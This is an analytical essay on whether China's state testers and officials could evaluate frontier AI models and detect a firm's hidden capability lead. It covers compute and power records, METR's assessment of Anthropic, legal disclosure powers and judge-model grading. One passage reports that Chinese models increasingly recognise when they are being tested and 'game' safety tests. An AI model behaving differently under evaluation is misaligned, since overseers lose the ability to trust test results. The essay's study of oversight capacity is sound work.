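At least one state-backed test seems to have been limited by its hardware. In 2025 Liu and colleagues ran most of the open-weight models on eight Nvidia A100 chips, but used a vendor's online service for DeepSeek's models, although DeepSeek had published the weights. Those models were probably too large for the chips. At one byte per parameter, a 685-billion-parameter model takes up 685 gigabytes, and eight A100s hold at most 640. By using the online service, the laboratory gave up some of the control it would have had if it had run the published weights itself.

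The laboratory trains its own AI models, so it must have had many more than eight chips. It assigned eight to this evaluation, which may reflect its priorities more than a shortage.

A research group might not be able to justify paying for far more attempts for one paper, but a ministry that wanted the answer could easily afford them. UK AISI's estimate of $46 for one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of the cost. At that rate, testing ten models on 32 such tasks would cost about $74,000 with five attempts per task for each model, or about $2.9 million with 200. Most of the Shanghai tasks are shorter than that simulated attack, so the real cost would probably be lower.

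Good evaluation engineers may be harder to get than chips. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that DeepSeek was advertising research jobs at up to 110,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, or up to 1.54 million yuan annually. An ordinary public institute would probably struggle to match that. The Shanghai laboratory competes for the same people to build its own models, so it may pay considerably more than CAICT. Little public evidence exists on what either pays its testers, so the size of the gap with the firms is a guess.

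Testers also depend on the model behaving normally during tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This makes any test result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

### Testers elsewhere depend on firms too

Much of this is also true of testers in other countries. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and METR relied on free access to Anthropic's models to study Anthropic. UK AISI, which has far more money than most testers, also gave each model five attempts at its short hacking tasks.

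Western companies are also largely free to assess themselves. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that the public was "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading American developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

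Dependence is a matter of degree, and some of it improves the test. A developer usually knows which settings make its model perform best, and a tester who ignores that advice may underestimate the model. Dependence becomes a problem when the tester can't check the developer's help. A tester who has the model's weights can compare the recommended prompt with ten others, but one who receives only a finished score can't make that comparison.

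The Chinese testers' ties to the industry go beyond technical advice. CAICT develops its tests with the companies, and the independent monitor Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. The Shanghai laboratory competes with the firms it evaluates. Graylin and colleagues describe it as a frontier developer, a commercial operation and a government-supported research institution.

The laboratory trains its own large models, which gives its staff skills that outside testers seldom acquire, such as comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training. But a poor score for Alibaba or Moonshot could benefit those models, which is a good reason to have another institute repeat the laboratory's most important results.

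### Which safeguards Chinese testers use

A private set of questions is the hardest safeguard to find in China's published tests. Beijing-AISI has released its benchmark on GitHub, and many of the Shanghai hacking tasks use publicly known flaws. Yang and colleagues also published their questions, but kept back their detailed safety rules and the tools that produce the disguises so they could make fresh questions for a later test. CAC officials come closer to having a private set when they put their own questions to a chatbot during registration, but these mostly concern political content.

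Using judge models from several companies reduces the influence of any one company. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Cohere found that a panel of smaller models from different makers did better than a single large judge, showed less favouritism and cost less than a seventh as much. Yang and colleagues also had several models label each answer, with a "disputed" category for unclear cases, whereas Beijing-AISI relies on one main judge.

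People can also check the work of models used as judges. In Yang and colleagues' study, three safety experts reviewed samples of the labels without seeing the models' judgments. Beijing-AISI had people check its questions, but in describing its grading it does not mention comparing a sample of GPT-4o's grades with human ones.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) shows that a small team can combine these safeguards with few resources. It tested five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and used Anthropic's Claude as the main judge, so the main judge never graded a model from its own maker. GPT-4o regraded 250 of the answers, but this check was less independent because GPT-4o was one of the five models tested.

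Finally, one person labelled 185 answers without seeing Claude's grades. The study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two agreed with a κ of 0.86 on whether a model had unsafely complied with a request. If they would have agreed 60% of the time by chance, for instance, a κ of 0.86 means they actually agreed about 94% of the time. One annotator can be wrong, so a state tester should use several. But labelling 185 answers takes only a few days, so cost is not a good reason for a city-funded benchmark to leave it out.

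## Could the state discover a lead that a firm had not made public?

Testers can't use a secret set of questions on a model they don't know exists. Suppose a Chinese firm trains a model far stronger than anything released, uses it only for its own research and tells nobody. The firm hasn't launched a service or sent technology abroad, so it has nothing to register. Officials would probably pick up hints of unusual activity, which could help them decide which firm to question. But to find out how strong the model was, they would need people who can interpret a laboratory's internal data.

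### Chips, power and data centres

The state knows a lot about who buys advanced chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved DeepSeek's purchase of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, on conditions that the NDRC was still deciding. A ministry that approves purchases learns how many chips a firm wants and can ask what they are for.

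Heavy power use is also hard to hide, because state-owned companies run the grid and large data centres need an energy review before construction. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the NDRC had begun a national assessment of data centres after a building boom. The state could probably use such records to identify a firm that had tripled its computing power inside China, but they would be less useful for tracking chips that a firm rents abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia.

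Some important training runs are too small to stand out in electricity use. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, or about eight weeks. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the cluster needed about three megawatts. A big data centre can draw a hundred times as much. DeepSeek's figure leaves out all the experiments before the final run, but no grid company would have had a reason to report such a customer.

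A gain from better methods would leave no trace in these records at all. As a rough model, a firm's effective computing power is

*E* = *C* × *a*,

where *C* is the computing it actually uses and *a* is the efficiency of its methods. If two firms each run 10,000 chips for three months, and one has found a method four times as efficient, its *E* is four times as large. The two electricity bills are the same.

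In November 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident the speed-up had not come from faster growth in training compute. An official who tracked only Anthropic's computing power would have missed the speed-up.

Purchase and power records also do not show what the chips are being used for. A firm that doubles its electricity use may be training an unusually capable model or serving twice as many customers.

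### Shareholders and Party branches

The state also has people inside some companies. In April 2021 an investor linked to the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported a similar 1% stake in a media subsidiary of Alibaba. These stakes, often called golden shares, gave officials a say in businesses that distribute news and video. A director can ask about budgets and plans, but it is unknown whether the state's directors hear about unreleased models. The research teams may not belong to the subsidiaries where those directors sit on the board.

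Ordinary state investment reaches further into AI. Funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in March 2025, and a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had invested in a batch of projects by October 2026, according to Caixin. An investor normally sees accounts, forecasts and demonstrations. A firm that wants money has a strong reason to show its best work and some reason to exaggerate it, so state investors are well placed to hear about a lead that the firm wants to advertise. But a secretive firm with plenty of cash doesn't need to accept state investors. DeepSeek, for example, grew with money from its founder's own hedge fund.

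Party organisations are more widespread than state shareholdings. The Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are three or more Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to support it. Nearly every sizeable AI developer should therefore have one. In a private firm, the branch's formal duties are to promote Party policy, see that the company obeys the law and look after the interests of staff. They do not include technical reporting. A branch secretary might well hear informally from researchers that a training run had gone surprisingly well, but it is unknown whether any branch has passed on such news.

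### Informants and research staff

Under public rules from 2022, the Ministry of State Security can pay more than 100,000 yuan for a tip about conduct that endangers national security. Training an excellent model is not such conduct, so the scheme is poorly suited to finding one. The ministry may also have secret contacts inside AI firms to watch for foreign spies trying to recruit there. This is an inference from its counter-espionage work, and there is no public evidence of what such contacts report.

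Officials talk to senior researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid visiting the United States, and that anyone who went had to announce the trip beforehand and brief officials afterwards. These briefings are about foreigners, but an official could easily use one to ask how work was going in China.

Researchers would be the best human source, because a dozen of them might have used the hidden model every day, but their impressions would be hard to turn into a measurement. Anthropic surveyed its own staff about their use of its models for a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A single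 informant would be an even smaller sample. If the informant reported that everyone at the firm was amazed by the model, it could be anywhere from three months to two years ahead of its rivals.

### Sudden gains in a firm's products

A firm with a much better internal model would probably use it to write software, run experiments and train smaller models for sale. Outsiders might notice quicker releases, lower prices or a cheap model that suddenly performed like an expensive one. CAICT's Fangsheng tests compare products on the market, so they could detect the last of these signs.

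Officials follow released models. On 31 July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman cited models with around a trillion parameters from DeepSeek and Moonshot as examples of China's progress in AI (IT之家, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). This is public information about the size of published models, so it would not help anyone find a hidden lead. The NDRC may know more privately than its spokesman said at one press conference.

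Product gains are also a late sign of a lead, and they can have ordinary explanations. A price cut may reflect a subsidy, and a burst of releases may mean that several teams happened to finish at the same time. A firm that wanted to keep its lead secret could also leave its products unchanged.

Taken together, the signals are good for choosing which firms to question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any quarter there is a 2% chance that a particular firm has a large hidden lead. If it does, the signals look suspicious 60% of the time. If it doesn't, they look suspicious 15% of the time, because firms also buy chips and cut prices for ordinary reasons. A firm that looked suspicious would then have about an 8% chance of hiding a large lead. That would be high enough to justify a visit but too low to be a good basis for a report to the Politburo.

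### What METR needed inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public example of what such a visit involves. METR wanted to know how fast the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI doing the research. The pace of improvement is only an indirect measure of who leads, but a firm that improves faster than its rivals for long enough will have a lead.

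The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny gives the estimates, where 1 is the company's pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

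| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These ranges imply leads of very different sizes. If two firms start level and one continues at the old pace while the other improves *r* times as fast, the faster firm will lead after a year by *r* − 1 years of progress at the old pace. That is about five weeks if *r* = 1.1 and almost two years if *r* = 2.9. METR's best estimate, a doubling, would put the faster firm a year ahead. METR had eleven weeks, willing hosts and specialist staff, yet different ways of analysing the same index still produced this range.

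METR could not fully explain why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR had inside access to Anthropic for this work but had to judge other developers from outside. The Chinese state would have an advantage here, because it could in principle ask DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba for the same internal data in the same week.

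Whoever obtained the data would still have to interpret it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up at the time of the assessment, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Anthropic cut most of the best evidence from the published report, including forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

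Headlines leave out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A Chinese leader would probably receive a similarly short summary, and would depend on its writer to point out what it left out.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, but the company could still limit the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. A state with the power to compel disclosure could have insisted that the check go ahead.

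### Can the state simply order a firm to tell it?

Some people would say that China's government has no need for a permanent body of testers, because it can make any company disclose anything. The argument rests on four premises:

- The state has the legal power to demand the information.
- Officials know when to use that power.
- Officials know what to ask for.
- Officials can check the answer.

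The legal power is the easiest to defend. Several laws bear on it:

| Law | What it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations must assist intelligence work; officers with approval may enter restricted premises, question people and examine files | The powers belong to state security, police and military intelligence bodies |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017, revised version in force 2026) | Network operators must give the police and state security technical support | Only for protecting national security or investigating crime |
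| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations must cooperate when the police or state security need data | The same two purposes, after a strict approval procedure |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give technical help | Covers services offered to the public |

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, which would include a model's weights and test logs. Chinese authorities can interpret "national security" broadly, and a company would be unwise to contest their interpretation in court.

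The state has also shown that it can investigate a technology company from the inside. In July 2021 seven government bodies, including the CAC, the MPS and the MSS, sent staff into the ride-hailing firm Didi for a cybersecurity review. A year later the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan and published precise counts of the firm's violations, which included taking nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums.

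The main objection is that the police and intelligence bodies can use these powers to demand almost anything, but these laws give MIIT, which has the model testers at CAICT, no comparable power over unreleased models. Officials could get round this by forming a joint team, as they did at Didi. Formal penalties are also small. A company that refuses to hand over data under the Data Security Law can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, less than some DeepSeek researchers could earn in a year, although any firm would expect further consequences.

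Legal power doesn't guarantee full cooperation, either. Asia Society writes that early efforts to list the data held by large technology firms have reportedly met resistance, because the data is commercially valuable. A hidden model would be worth far more, so a firm would have more reason to resist. Even so, if senior leaders wanted one firm's model badly enough, they could almost certainly get it.

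Officials would find it harder to know when to ask. The best evidence that they would know is the commerce ministry's talks with AI firms in the summer of 2026, which covered some unreleased models. But officials may have known only what the firms chose to mention.

State bodies could avoid the problem by asking every leading developer the same questions every three months. That would be a sensible policy, but someone would have to write the questions, read the answers and notice when one firm's answers had changed. Even without a testing laboratory, a government that did this every quarter would have a standing capacity to assess AI, which would largely defeat the argument that it can do without one.

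Officials also need to ask the right questions. A laboratory has many saved versions of a model, and one that looks ordinary in a chat may be far more capable with the right tools and a large budget for each task. If officials asked a firm what its best model was, it could answer truthfully about the version it was preparing to sell. The list in the Interim Measures covers the source, size, type and labelling of training data and how the algorithm works, but doesn't specifically mention test results.

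In favour of the premise, officials could copy better questions from others. Drawing on METR's work, they could request results for every internal version on the same tests, a record of large training runs, estimates of how much progress came from new methods, and data on how far AI is doing the research. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could draft such a list in a week because they already employ people who know how laboratories work, but the argument says the state can do without that kind of capacity.

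Even a carefully worded answer can mislead. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, but a minister who read only the public version would have got the wrong impression.

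### Checking the answer

Fear of punishment is the best reason to think officials could rely on what a firm told them. A founder who lied to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) would risk much more than a fine. Lying would also be difficult, because a laboratory's work leaves thousands of connected records, and investigators could separately question the many employees who knew the truth.

Signals that are weak on their own become more useful at this stage. Suppose a firm runs 30,000 chips for 90 days, which is 64.8 million chip-hours. It tells inspectors that training took 20 million and serving customers took 25 million. The inspectors can ask what happened to the other 19.8 million. Idle chips and failed experiments might explain all of it. To check, the inspectors would probably need an engineer rather than a lawyer, because an engineer would know which logs to request.

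Honest answers can also be wrong. Z.ai misjudged how quickly GLM-5.3 would learn to hack, so threats would not have produced a better forecast. The surest check would be for investigators to seize the weights and run the model themselves. They would then face all the difficulties of elicitation, and would need to get an unfamiliar model working well without much help from frightened or resentful staff.

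Improvised teams are also at a disadvantage because investigations take time. The Didi investigation took about a year, and the investigators were counting violations of existing rules. In that time, a firm improving at twice the old pace would have made what used to be two years' worth of progress.

The argument's main error is in its last step. The power to compel would give Chinese officials the access that METR had to negotiate, and the company would lose its right to remove material from the report. But officials would still need people who could judge what they received, and a government that starts looking for them only after a warning will probably be too late.

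### Could rival engineers check the leader?

The strongest reply is that the state can borrow such people. It could order Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot each to lend four engineers for a month, add a few from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and send them into the leading firm accompanied by an MSS officer. They would need no training, because they would already know where a laboratory keeps its best results and how to tell a real advance from a misleading benchmark result.

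The idea fits Chinese practice quite well. Asia Society says the NDRC's AI work relies on agile task forces, which appear to draw staff from other ministries and local commissions. In at least one dangerous industry, nuclear power, rivals also inspect each other's plants, sending teams of their own engineers through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

Nuclear operators, though, rarely compete for the same customers, and an accident at one plant hurts them all. AI engineers would be judging a competitor that threatens their employer. They might call its model dangerous so that the state would restrain it, or dismiss its lead as hype so that the next state fund would invest in their employer instead. Putting engineers from three rivals on the team would not cancel these biases if all three wanted the leader to lose.

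METR had to deal with a much milder conflict of interest because one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A Chinese inspection team made up of rivals would have no such colleague unless it also included people from universities or CAICT.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic said its redactions withheld information that could speed up other developers. If a firm leads because it has better methods, the best evidence is a description of those methods, which an engineer from a rival firm would still know after returning to work there. The state could ban the inspectors from working on similar models for a year, but that would make good engineers very reluctant to serve. It could also let them give the model tasks without seeing how the firm had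 trained it. They would then learn what the model could do, but less about how quickly the firm would improve it.

Beijing might not mind the leak, since spreading one firm's discovery to five others could help the country. But firms would expect this and would have a strong reason to hide their next discovery or never write it down. Tolerating the leak would also be hard to reconcile with the tougher penalties for stealing AI technology that, according to The Straits Times, officials discussed with the firms in the summer of 2026.

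State laboratories would be less likely to pass secrets to a competitor, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most skilled of them, is itself a competitor. Beijing-AISI has less to gain from a leading firm's methods, so its researchers would be a better choice to lead the team, with borrowed engineers as advisers.

The remedy becomes less effective as the lead grows. Reviewers from weaker laboratories can still recognise success where a computer can check it, such as when a model breaks into a test network or proves a theorem. But they may run out of tasks that are hard enough. If the model solves all 60 of the hardest problems they can set, they can be 95% confident that its success rate on such problems is above about 95%. On CAISI's scale, that places the model at least 500 points above the difficulty of the problems, but the reviewers could not tell from these results whether it was 600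 or 2,000 points above. Anthropic has the same problem with its internal benchmarks, because its models are close to the maximum score on many of them.

Reviewers could get a better estimate by also testing the leading firm's older models. If the January version solves 10% of a new set of problems, the April version 40% and the unreleased one 90%, the reviewers learn how fast the firm's models are improving, even if nobody else can solve any of the problems. This depends on the firm handing over genuine old versions. The reviewers would also need problems that are too hard for them to solve but whose answers they can check. Writing those takes months, so someone would have to start before there was a leader to inspect.

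### Proposals for new powers

Chinese scholars and officials have suggested several legal changes, most of which deal more with what the state may do about a dangerous model than with how it would find one.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. AI Safety in China explains that he presents this as a "safety valve" to add once a comprehensive AI law exists, and that he insists on strict conditions to prevent abuse. Because the power would cover development, it could reach a model that the firm never meant to release. It would also remove doubt about who has the authority to act, which Zhou considers a weakness of the current rules.

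His conditions would have to describe something that officials can observe. If the trigger is a model that could escape human control or threaten human survival, somebody has to decide whether a model qualifies. If the State Council relied on the developer's opinion, it could hardly stop a developer who thought the model did not qualify. Zhou's academy has gone a little further in its outline for a new model AI law, which would make developers monitor and assess extreme risks throughout an AI model's life, but the firm would still do the measuring.

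The Tongji scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe propose a permanent centre, which would be closer to a standing capacity. It would bring together industry, safety experts and regulators, and unify the methods for judging risk. The scholars would sort models into three tiers by capability and how far they could spread. According to AI Safety in China, they think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change that.

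A centre like this would give the state experienced testers who could assess a firm's internal model in an emergency. But its remit is open-source AI, which outsiders can already test. Extending that remit to models kept in-house would require a new legal duty for firms to disclose that such models exist. Industry's role in the centre would also revive the problem of rivals judging one another, though permanent staff could limit it.

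The government's own plans are less specific. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, announced that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council first announced plans for one in 2023, so faster work doesn't mean a law is close. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one now.

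The phrase "whole life cycle" is the most promising basis for finding hidden models, because a model's life cycle begins long before its release. Developers and operators would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). But a model may be far ahead of every rival without having caused an incident, and its developer may sincerely believe it is safe. Wang promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to lighten the burden on companies, which makes an early duty to hand over unreleased models less likely.

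California already imposes a narrow version of the duty that Chinese law lacks. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A Chinese law could ask for more, such as test results for every internal model that outperforms the firm's best released model by a set margin. If the firm complied, the CAC or MIIT would learn of a lead within weeks. The agency would also need a few people who could tell whether the firm had complied.
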